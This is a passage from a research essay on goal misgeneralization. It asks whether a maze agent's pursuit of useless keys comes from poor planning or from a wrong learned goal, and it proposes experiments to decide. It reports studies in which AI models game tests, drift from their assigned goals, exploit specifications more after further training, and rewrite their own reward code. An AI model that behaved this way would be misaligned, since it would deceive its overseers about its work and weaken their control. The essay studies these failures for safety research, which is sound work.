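| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% |

The amount of reward lost by pursuing the wrong goal may explain part of the difference between CoinRun and the keys game. An agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward, while one that detours for a key often just opens a chest later. But an agent that goes to an empty corner also loses the whole reward, and that habit was as persistent as key-collecting.

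No single percentage of key-rich mazes would correct every agent, because the result also depends on how the agent's input represents the maze. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues normally encoded the dish's position six times in that input and the cheese's position once. When they encoded the dish only once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels.

### Longer training and better-chosen levels

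Abdel Sadek and colleagues also extended ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When one level in a thousand was distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. With rarer distinguishing levels, further training brought diminishing returns. They ran three agents per setting and did not repeat the test with keys.

Where longer training did help, it may have done so by showing the agent more distinguishing levels rather than by making it more skilled. If one level in a thousand is a distinguishing level, an agent meets about 1,600 of them in 200 million steps and about 11,700 in 1.5 billion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present longer training as another way to give the agent more experience of these levels.

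A more direct way is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent earns there. Minimax-regret training tries to minimize the agent's largest regret across levels. When the agent can see the whole level, some policy is perfect in every one, so this minimum is zero. Theorem 2 shows that an agent within ε of the minimum falls at most ε short of the best return under any mix of levels. The guarantee requires that training can include any of these levels and that the true reward is reliable in all of them.

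In practice, a program keeps a store of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high, and the agent trains on them repeatedly. The most flexible method tested, ACCEL, also adds edited copies of those levels. In the keys game, checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests gave the best return, which was needed to calculate regret exactly. With exact regret, ACCEL was robust at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

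Without that calculation, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead estimated the best return in each level from the highest return an agent had achieved there during training. An agent is unlikely to earn a high return by chance in a level with only three chests, so the estimate was too low and the level seemed to offer little room for improvement.

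The agents had the same network design and the same number of policy training steps under each method, so the differences came from the levels they trained on. This is good evidence that data can correct the habit without increasing the agent's capacity, but it doesn't show what the data corrected. In a key-rich level, the critic can learn that a surplus key adds nothing, and the actor can learn to walk past it. This would fix a stale value estimate, but it could equally weaken an internal reward for keys.

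### Goals left over from earlier training

Later training may also leave an old goal unchanged. Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents to reach a second object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Of the 108 agents in their main analysis, 96 went through both stages.

Brown and Young then gave every agent a choice between two objects in new mazes. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. To test whether an agent's choices were consistent, they fitted a score for each object to three quarters of the pairs and used the scores to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs.

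The agents' preferences were therefore orderly even in situations training had not covered. This doesn't show that the agents had internal rewards, because a network with learned attractions of different strengths could produce the same ranking. But the preferences were stable enough to trace back to training.

After the second stage, the agents still valued the features they had learned to value in the first, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more during the second stage, and they learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which training raises the values of the current object's features only until the object as a whole is worth enough.

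In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, all features are equally easy to learn, and training stops when the goal object is worth 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross is already worth 0.50 because of its shape. Training adds only the remaining 0.50, which it splits between black and cross. Red keeps its value because the second stage never involves a red object. A version of the model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so order seems to explain only a small part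 of the variation.

If an attraction to keys behaved like the value of red in this example, an agent could keep it while becoming much better at mazes, as long as the attraction never reduced its reward during the new training. But Brown and Young rewarded the first object directly, whereas picking up a key in the keys game never earned reward. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about whether goals persist than about whether a means can become a goal. The 96 agents also had no chance to learn that pursuing the old object was a mistake, because the mazes in the second stage contained only the new one. Brown and Young used one network design and trained each agent only once.

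### When a language model should drop an intermediate goal

Neither of these maze studies varied network size. Most of the evidence about larger and more capable models comes from language models, which developers now use as agents by giving them instructions and tools. Those instructions can include an intermediate goal and the condition for dropping it.

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether models drop such a goal on time. The models managed a simulated stock portfolio with the final goal of reducing its carbon emissions. The researchers told them to maximize profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones. Each model had to check the fund's size and recognize for itself when to switch. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, and the researchers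 measured behaviour over the next 10.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched goals almost perfectly, even after 64 steps. In 240 runs, some with messages urging it to keep pursuing profits, it never bought the wrong stocks after it should have switched. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. When the models were asked at the end of runs with those messages what goal they were following, GPT-4o mini described something close to the profit goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

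This seems to support the idea that more capable models stop pursuing a means once it has served its purpose, although the weaker models may instead have been copying their own earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with meaningless sentences and found that models exposed to more of these sentences were more likely to continue in the same way. The models that had drifted most in the main test tended to be the most susceptible to this effect. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers treat this only as suggestive evidence.

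In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up with newer models, Menon, Saebo and colleagues reversed the two goals, so that the models had to reduce emissions first and then maximize profits. The newer models consistently recognized when to switch, and most then drifted little. However, Qwen3-235B and both the standard and reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fully act on the new goal, even though they recognized that the intermediate one had expired.

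Menon and colleagues also had newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had failed to switch properly. When the first phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all the drift within 10 steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Arike and colleagues had also found that more drift came from failing to sell than from buying. The equivalent in the maze would be an agent that stops collecting keys but tends to keep the ones it has.

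Extra reasoning had mixed effects. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions partway through a run. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version readily adopted the new one. But reasoning did not prevent Sonnet 4.5 from drifting when it had to drop an intermediate goal.

In both the portfolio task and the keys game, the agent has to stop pursuing something that was useful earlier. The main difference is that the portfolio model's instructions contained both the profit goal and the rule for dropping it, while the keys agent acquired its habit in training and never received such a rule. Arike and colleagues caution that they did not study goals that models acquire in training.

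### Tools that a model does not need

A needless tool call is a closer counterpart to a surplus key. Language-model agents can use tools such as search engines or calculators. When training rewards only correct answers, a tool is useful only for getting one. If a model already knows the answer, the call only wastes time.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that on 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls and Llama-3.3-70B, which has about 40 times as many parameters, made 1,482. The larger model still called tools on easy tasks, but the two models come from different developers and had different training, so size may not explain why it made more calls.

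Training itself may affect how often models use tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers used tools 65 per cent more than other open models. The leading commercial models used them least, which the paper attributes to their greater ability to solve problems unaided. Needless tool calls could also lower scores. On simple problems, Gemini 3 scored 11.49 per cent lower with tools than without them.

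Asking models to reason before acting removed some unnecessary calls, but it also removed necessary ones. It reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent, because the model described calls without producing valid ones. Fewer calls therefore did not prove better judgement. Similarly, an agent that collects fewer keys after a change to its planning may just have become worse at collecting them.

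### Passing tests instead of doing the task

Coding agents also provide evidence about capability, though they are less like the keys agent. Programmers use tests to check whether code works, so passing a test is normally a sign of success, not the program's purpose. But developers often reward models for passing tests in training, so a model that pursues passing tests as an end in itself may have learned exactly what its training rewarded.

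In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification, so a model could pass the tests only by violating it. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one set of tasks from real software projects and 2.9 per cent of the time on comparable versions of shorter programming problems. More capable models generally cheated more on the software projects, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

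GPT-5's behaviour also depended heavily on its instructions. On another set of short problems, Zhong and colleagues reduced its cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent by telling it to stop and explain when a test was flawed. If passing tests had been a fixed goal, the instruction would probably not have worked so well. GPT-5 may have treated passing the tests as what the user wanted until the instruction ruled that out. With the same instruction, o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time.

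*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but no model eliminated it. The larger gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

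A good enough programmer can pass both sets of tests in *SpecBench* by writing a program that works, so greater skill gives a model an honest way to pass the visible tests. No honest solution passes in *ImpossibleBench*, where greater skill instead helps a model find a way to cheat. Key-scarce mazes are like *SpecBench* in that a skilled agent can serve both goals at once. In mazes with surplus keys, the goals conflict as they do in *ImpossibleBench*, but much less, because the agent can usually collect the keys and still open the chests.

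*SpecBench* is also weaker evidence about goals than its results might suggest, because a model may fail the hidden tests when it is trying to build a large program properly but can't. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became more severe. But the visible tests guided each attempt, so extra attempts gave the agents more opportunities both to write better programs and to fit those tests.

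### Separating training from extra thought

These comparisons between models don't separate the effects of size, data and training method. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of training. It compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning for reasoning. The paper tested the models in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales agent could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

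In every pair, the further-trained model exploited these opportunities more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Coding problems were a large part of the models' reinforcement learning, so they may have practised similar shortcuts in training. Some of the increase could also reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it.

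Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then varied how much a model reasoned before acting, which is closer to improving its planning while leaving its goals unchanged. All six models exploited the tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the differences were small, and the error bars overlapped for three models. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude models exploited the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as at any other level. On this evidence, further training had a larger and more consistent effect than more reasoning.

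Other studies suggest that neither more training nor a larger model will reliably undo a shortcut. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave models text versions of small grid games, with a visible reward and a hidden score that captured what the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning did not correct the models' behaviour at any size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models found a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before they encountered the safe one. The keys agent similarly lacked experience with surplus keys, but here the visible reward was itself an imperfect measure of what the designers wanted.

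In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward, though in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that neither retraining the models to behave properly nor training them to be harmless eliminated this. It also cautions that such an artificial series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training. The result shows that a learned shortcut can survive attempts to remove it, but unlike the keys agent, these models had been rewarded for shortcuts throughout.

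### Whether larger models make more consistent mistakes

If larger models pursued wrong goals more effectively, their mistakes might become more consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models the same questions at least 30 times in most experiments. They divided the models' errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. An agent that always fetched every surplus key would have high bias, while one that fetched them only on some runs would have more variance.

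The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

To compare learning a goal with learning to reach it, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the larger networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it steadily over many steps.

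That gives some support to the view that greater capability corrects a wrong goal, but the comparison with keys is limited. The training examples always led towards the same correct point, so no other target fitted the data equally well, whereas in the key-scarce mazes collecting keys did. A larger network trained only in those mazes might become more skilful without getting any evidence about which goal to pursue.

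Consistent errors also would not show whether the keys agent had a stale value estimate or an internal reward for keys, because both would count as bias under Hägele and colleagues' measure.

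## Experiments that could tell the two readings apart

A stale value estimate and an internal reward for keys can produce the same behaviour, so watching the finished agent for longer won't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that no policy has a unique split into a planning method and a reward. Neither observing the policy in more environments nor preferring simple explanations settles which split is right. But an experimenter who builds the agent can change how it plans while leaving its reward alone.

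### Changing the planner and nothing else

An experimenter could train an agent in mazes where keys are scarce, using three separate networks: a world model, a reward model that predicts immediate reward, and a value estimate. The experimenter would then freeze the reward model and the value estimate, move the agent to mazes with surplus keys, and increase its lookahead depth one step at a time. Each depth would be tested with three world models: the one the agent learned in training, the same model after further training on key-rich mazes without reward information, and the exact rules of the game. The search should try every sequence of moves, because a learned policy could steer it back towards keys.

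The reward model in an agent like this would probably predict almost no reward for picking up a key, so the planning-error reading would be true nearly by construction. The experiment therefore also needs agents with a wrong goal, which the experimenter can create by adding a fixed reward per key to the frozen reward model. If the behavioural measures classify these known cases correctly, researchers can use them with more confidence on agents whose parts they can't inspect.

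There are four things to measure at each depth:

- how many surplus keys the agent takes before the last chest
- the order in which it visits keys and chests
- how long its routes are, compared with the shortest route through the same keys
- how far its return falls short of the best possible, both under the true reward and under a key reward of one point for each key picked up

The predicted curves come from the earlier corridor, with the chest to the agent's right and three surplus keys to its left, and again use a discount of 0.9. The table shows how many surplus keys each agent takes before the chest. As before, the two agents with a wrong goal have a value estimate of zero.

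| Lookahead depth | Chest goal, stale estimate of 0.8 per key | Wrong goal, 0.5 per key | Wrong goal, 0.2 per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3, chest out of range | 3, chest out of range | 3, chest out of range |
| 4 to 5 | 3, chest out of range | 3, chest out of range | 0 |
| 6 | 3, chest out of range | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 to 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 or more | 0 | 3 | 0 |

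The planning-error reading predicts that the number of keys will stay flat as planning depth increases, then drop suddenly to zero. A strong wrong goal predicts that the number will never settle at zero. A weak wrong goal predicts that it will end at zero too, but only after falling to zero, climbing back to three and dropping again between depths 4 and 10. An experimenter who tested only very deep planners would therefore miss a weak wrong goal. Averaging over many mazes would blur these patterns because the drop comes at a different depth in each layout, so it would be better to plot mazes with similar distances together.

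True return can rise with depth under either reading, so the experimenter needs to measure the shortfall under both rewards. With a wrong goal of 0.5 per key, the agent has no shortfall under the key reward from depth 8 onwards, but its shortfall under the true reward stays at 0.307. From depth 10, the agent with the stale estimate has no shortfall under the true reward and a shortfall of 1.389 under the key reward.

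Both readings predict shorter routes as the world model improves. If a better world model also reduces the number of surplus keys at the same planning depth, the agent had probably been making wrong predictions, such as expecting chests that weren't there. If the number falls only when planning depth increases, the value estimate is the more likely cause.

### Reference agents and other explanations

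Barnett suggested a test that needs no access to the trained agent's internal parts. It compares the agent with two hand-written agents, an optimal key collector and an optimal chest-opener, in a much larger maze with plenty of keys. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector than the chest-opener, he would conclude that it had learned the wrong objective.

That conclusion doesn't follow if the agent plans badly. In the corridor, the planner with the stale estimate takes all three keys at depths 7 to 9 and then opens the chest, so it resembles the key collector even though its internal reward is only for chests. Repeating the comparison at every depth would make it more useful. If the planning-error reading is right, the agent should come to resemble the chest-opener as its planning improves, whereas an agent with a strong wrong goal should stay close to the key collector.

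Shah and colleagues made a similar comparison in a grid game in which an agent earns points for apples and loses points when monsters catch it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn nothing. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at about the same rate as a random agent once the monsters were gone. That rate suggests how many shields an agent collects by accident.

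A keys experiment needs a baseline for how many surplus keys an agent would step on without seeking them, because some lie on the way to a chest. An experimenter could hide the surplus keys from the agent's view and count how many it still steps on. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline in CoinRun, where they calculated how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it.

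The maze should be fully visible, so that exploring and forgetting can't explain the detours. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose fully visible grids for this reason in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, after finding that even leading language models did badly in partly hidden grids and often retraced their steps for no purpose.

Removing the inventory icons would leave the original agent unable to tell whether it could open a chest, because it has no memory and the icons are its only record of whether it has a key. The experimenter could instead show the number of keys as a plain bar from the start of training.

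### What an agent will pay for a useless key

In the original game, an agent loses so little by fetching a surplus key that it might do so even if it only slightly preferred keys. A penalty for taking keys would show how strong the preference is. Suppose keys no longer open anything in the rest of the maze, and the world model correctly predicts this. The agent must go through one of two doors and can't come back. Behind one door is a key that carries a penalty of c points, while opening a chest earns 1 point. The experimenter subtracts the penalty from the reward the planner uses and raises c until the agent chooses the other door.

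For an agent with a stale estimate of 0.8 per key, the key adds 0.8 × 0.9^H to the score of a plan, where H is the lookahead depth. The charge falls on the first step and subtracts 0.9c. If the agent also has an internal reward of w for picking up a key, that adds 0.9w. The highest price it will pay is therefore

c = w + 0.8 × 0.9^(H−1).

An agent that values holding a key at h per step, and has no stale estimate, will give up at most 10h(1 − 0.9^H) for one. The table uses h = 0.05.

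| Lookahead depth | Stale estimate only | Reward of 0.2 for picking up a key | Both | Reward of 0.05 per step for holding a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.525 | 0.200 | 0.725 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.310 | 0.200 | 0.510 | 0.326 |
| 20 | 0.108 | 0.200 | 0.308 | 0.439 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.497 |

If keys are only an instrumental subgoal, the reward the agent will give up for a key falls towards zero as planning improves. If the agent wants to pick up keys for their own sake, that amount levels off at the value it places on picking them up, so this test can detect even a weak wrong goal. A rising amount means the agent wants to hold keys. A potential-based reward would give the same falling curve as a stale estimate, but better planning corrects both, so the experimenter would still predict the effect correctly.

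The one-way doors are essential because without them the agent could return for the key. A planner with a stale estimate would then always plan to take the key on the last step of the simulation, when discounting makes the charge smallest. Each time it replanned, it would put this off again, so it would never incur the charge.

With the original discount of 0.999, an agent that gave up 0.98 in reward for a key at the shallowest depth would still give up 0.89 at a depth of 100, so the curve would look almost flat. The experimenter could train with a lower discount, or use episodes short enough for the planner to simulate to the end. The planner would then no longer use its value estimate, and an agent whose only goal is chests should give up nothing for a key.

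### Chests that open without keys

Another way to break the link is to let chests open without a key. If the agent collects keys only to open chests, it then has no reason to collect them.

This is close to a definition of intention that *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops from work in philosophy. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, a robot that gets coffee beans to make coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if it were going to have them anyway. The definition deliberately counts means as well as ends. A sensible agent that needs a key intends to get one on either reading, so guaranteeing the key does not distinguish the two readings. Guaranteeing access to the chest is more informative.

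Suppose the corridor is the same as before, but the agent starts without a key. The table shows how many keys the agent picks up before opening the chest.

| Agent | Chest needs a key | Chest opens without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chest goal, stale estimate, depth 5 | 3, then chest out of range | 3, then chest out of range |
| Chest goal, stale estimate, depth 13 or more | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong goal of 0.2 per key, unlimited depth | 3 | 0 |
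| Wrong goal of 0.5 per key, unlimited depth | 3 | 3 |

When the chest opens freely, an agent with a weak wrong goal behaves just like a deep planner that wants only chests. They differ when the chest needs a key, because the agent with the wrong goal takes two more keys than it needs. The experimenter should therefore run both versions.

The shallow planner fails the test even though it wants only chests. In the purely behavioural version of Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, the experimenter fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this version agrees with the one based on the agent's own beliefs and goals if the agent always chooses the best policy once an outcome is fixed, and switches policy only when it gains by switching. An agent that plans badly does not meet that condition. They apply the definition to CoinRun and conclude that the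 agent did not intend to get the coin, because it ran on to the end of the level even when the coin was right in front of it. The same reasoning would lead to the wrong conclusion that the depth-5 planner doesn't want the chest.

Changing the rules can also change more than the experimenter intended. In one of Ward and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this would mean GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognize what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a chest without a lock might look unfamiliar to a maze agent. But if the chest looked the same as before, the original keys agent could not detect that the rules had changed, since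 it has fixed weights, no memory and no world model to update.

A language model can learn from its instructions that the rules have changed. Arghal and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square in a grid written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without a key.

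Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association could be a stale expectation that keys will be useful or an attraction to keys themselves. The team did not vary how far ahead the model planned. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, gives models permission to take an action in two versions of a task, but the action helps with the task in only one of them. Comparing the two versions could help to isolate the role of usefulness.

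In the grid study, Arghal and colleagues also tried to separate wrong beliefs from wrong goals. They trained probes to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity, then worked out the best moves for that reconstruction. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. They did this in ordinary navigation tasks, not in the grids with useless keys, and the reconstructions were blurry. But a similar probe could show whether a keys agent represented that only one chest was left. If it did and still fetched every key, a mistaken representation of the maze could not explain this, although a stale value estimate still could.

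### Taking away the value of the chest

Psychologists test whether an animal acts to get a result by making the result less attractive. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before one test they drank their fill of that flavour, and before another they drank a different one. The lever gave nothing during the tests, so the mice could not learn anything new from pressing it. After limited training, they pressed less when they had just drunk the flavour they had worked for. Researchers call pressing goal-directed if it drops in this way, and a habit if it doesn't.

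An experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, described in Rigoli's *On the origin of the reward function* (2025), is closer to the keys problem. Rats first learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a chemical that caused sickness, but the rats still pressed a lever to see the cue. Rigoli concludes that they had come to want the cue for its own sake.

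The maze version would set the reward for chests to zero in the frozen reward model. An agent that wants keys for their own sake would keep collecting them, but so would an agent with a stale value estimate, because the estimate would still credit each key at the end of the simulation and nothing else in the maze would compete with it. Rigoli describes the cue's value as "cached", meaning that the rats had stored it from past experience, much as an agent stores a value estimate, and argues that it became part of their reward function. But the rats might have wanted the cue only because they weren't thinking far enough ahead to the sugar water, so their behaviour fits either reading. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can combine devaluation with the price test and see whether the price falls as planning depth increases.

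Animal studies also show that the agent must know about the change in value. In a study by Balleine that Rigoli describes, rats that had only ever eaten a food when hungry pressed a lever for it just as often when they were full, as long as no food arrived. Once they received the food while full, they soon stopped. Changing the chest reward in the game without changing the agent's reward model would be a mistake for the same reason, because the agent would not know that the chest's value had changed.

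The timing of the test also matters. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats responded to devaluation after 16 training sessions, but not after 2, 8 or 31. A maze agent could change during training too, so the experimenter should test copies saved at several stages.

### Two published criteria

Researchers already have two criteria for recognizing goal misgeneralization, but neither can replace these experiments. Langosco and colleagues used a formal test of goal-directedness from *Agents and Devices* (2018). The test assumes that an agent usually chooses the best move for its goal but sometimes moves at random. It recognizes paths to the old, wrong goal as goal-directed, and it can also estimate which goal the agent was pursuing.

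A short-sighted chest-seeker could easily pass as a key-seeker. At depths 7 to 9, the planner with the stale estimate takes three steps left to the keys and then seven steps right to the chest. An agent with unlimited foresight would choose all ten moves if it had a reward of 0.5 per key, but the three steps left would be mistakes if it wanted only the chest. If we average over every rate of random moves from 0 to 1, as Langosco and colleagues did, the path is about 135 times as likely with the key reward as with the chest reward alone, so the test would strongly favour a goal that the planner doesn't have.

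If the experimenter added short-sighted planners to the list of possible explanations, a chest-seeker with the right planning depth and estimate would fit the path as well as the key-seeker. The choice between them would then depend on which seemed more plausible beforehand. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that the method's inventors tested it only in small grids, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

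Shah and colleagues also require that a little tuning be enough for the system to do the intended task. They call this definition of capability provisional and illustrate the difficulty with an assistant that chooses flights by cost, number of stops and whether they are at night. If tuning means changing the weights on these three features, the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight but not the one with the fewest daytime flights, because that would require a new feature.

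In the planner with separate parts, an experimenter could quickly correct a stale estimate by lowering the value of each surplus key, or correct a wrong goal by removing the reward for keys. Both agents meet the requirement, so it doesn't distinguish between the two readings.

Tuning one part at a time would be more informative, provided the experimenter then tests the agent at other planning depths. Suppose an agent has a reward of 0.5 per key, and brief tuning changes only its value estimate. At depth 1, an estimate of −0.5 per key would cancel the reward, and the agent would no longer give up anything to get a useless key. At depth 10, discounting would shrink the effect of that estimate to 0.19, and the agent would give up as much as 0.31 to get one. The agent would therefore seem corrected at depth 1, but deeper planning would bring the old behaviour back.

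## Why the answer matters for safety

Developers will keep improving how well their systems plan, whether or not anyone settles this question. If wrongly learned subgoals are usually planning errors, better planning will remove many of them as a by-product. If they are usually terminal goals, better planning will leave them in place and make systems more effective at pursuing them, as Ngo and colleagues warn. Developers would also fix a planning error with better world models and deeper search, but would need to change the training data or the goal itself to fix a terminal goal.

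### The cost of acting on the wrong reading

Developers may have to choose a repair before they know which reading is true, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Developers improve the world model and search | Developers change the training data or the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning-error reading is true** | The fault disappears once planning is good enough, even in situations nobody foresaw | The fault disappears in situations the new data cover, at the cost of extra training, but may persist elsewhere |
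| **Terminal-goal reading is true** | The fault remains, and the system pursues the wrong goal more skilfully | The fault weakens or disappears if the new data make the wrong goal costly |

Improving the planning of a system with a wrong goal is the more dangerous mistake, partly because it can look like success. In the corridor with surplus keys, the agent with an internal reward of 0.5 per key earned more when its lookahead first improved, but it never did as well as a good chest-seeking agent.

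Changing the training data is safer, because mazes with surplus keys can correct a stale value estimate as well as a wrong goal. But developers have to know which situations to add. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major war, and that a change in any of them could expose a misgeneralized goal. Nobody could prepare data for every such change. A good planner with the right goal could work out the consequences of a change itself, so developers who wrongly blamed a system's goal might neglect to improve its planning, a repair that covers situations they had never thought of.

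Developers might also limit the system's planning. Marklund and colleagues conclude that when a system pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting its capabilities. That advice suits a system with a wrong goal, but it would preserve the fault in a system that only plans badly. In the corridor, a planner with a stale estimate keeps losing 0.307 points as long as developers keep its lookahead depth at 9 instead of 10.

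Some precautions work on either reading. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. Two models that treated surplus keys differently would agree in the training mazes but disagree once keys were plentiful, whether they differed in their value estimates or their rewards. But a system that acts only when all its models agree may be too cautious to be useful.

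### Wrong goals and ordinary mistakes

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than capability misgeneralization. They argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while an incompetent agent risks only accidents.

They base this on a theorem from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper models a world with limited resources in which people care about several things but give a machine a goal that includes only some of them. In its example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall welfare is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality.

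Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can fall below 0. Welfare is then 16. As the system gradually shifts resources towards its two targets, revenue and engagement, welfare rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two reach 0. Someone who checked only while welfare was rising would conclude that the goal was a good one.

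In this example the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach 0. The theorem covers cases where something the goal omits can fall much further. For any level of welfare, optimization will eventually push welfare below that level if the omitted quantity can fall far enough. The main condition is that gains in one thing people care about cannot make up for unlimited losses in another. The theorem is about goals that people specified incompletely, but it applies equally to a learned goal that omits the same things.

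In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, drew a related distinction between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, a system performs poorly, perhaps erratically, in a situation it can't handle. In a malign failure, it stays competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. Christiano was mainly concerned with malign failures, which he thought could threaten human survival even without any other dangerous technology. He did not think it necessary, or even possible, to rule out every benign failure.

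The keys agent doesn't fit clearly into either category. It moves through the maze skilfully and consistently favours keys, so its behaviour looks like a small malign failure. But if the cause is a planning error, better planning would correct it, as it would a benign failure. Christiano acknowledged that the boundary is not always sharp. If a system is slightly wrong about what people want and then searches hard for the best way to provide it, its mistake works against them systematically.

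One objection to treating mistakes as the lesser danger is that an incompetent system can cause a disaster if it controls something important. Christiano accepted this for high-stakes situations. Hägele and colleagues go further and expect accidents to be the more typical failure. They found that models' errors become less consistent as the models reason for longer, so they predict that future systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

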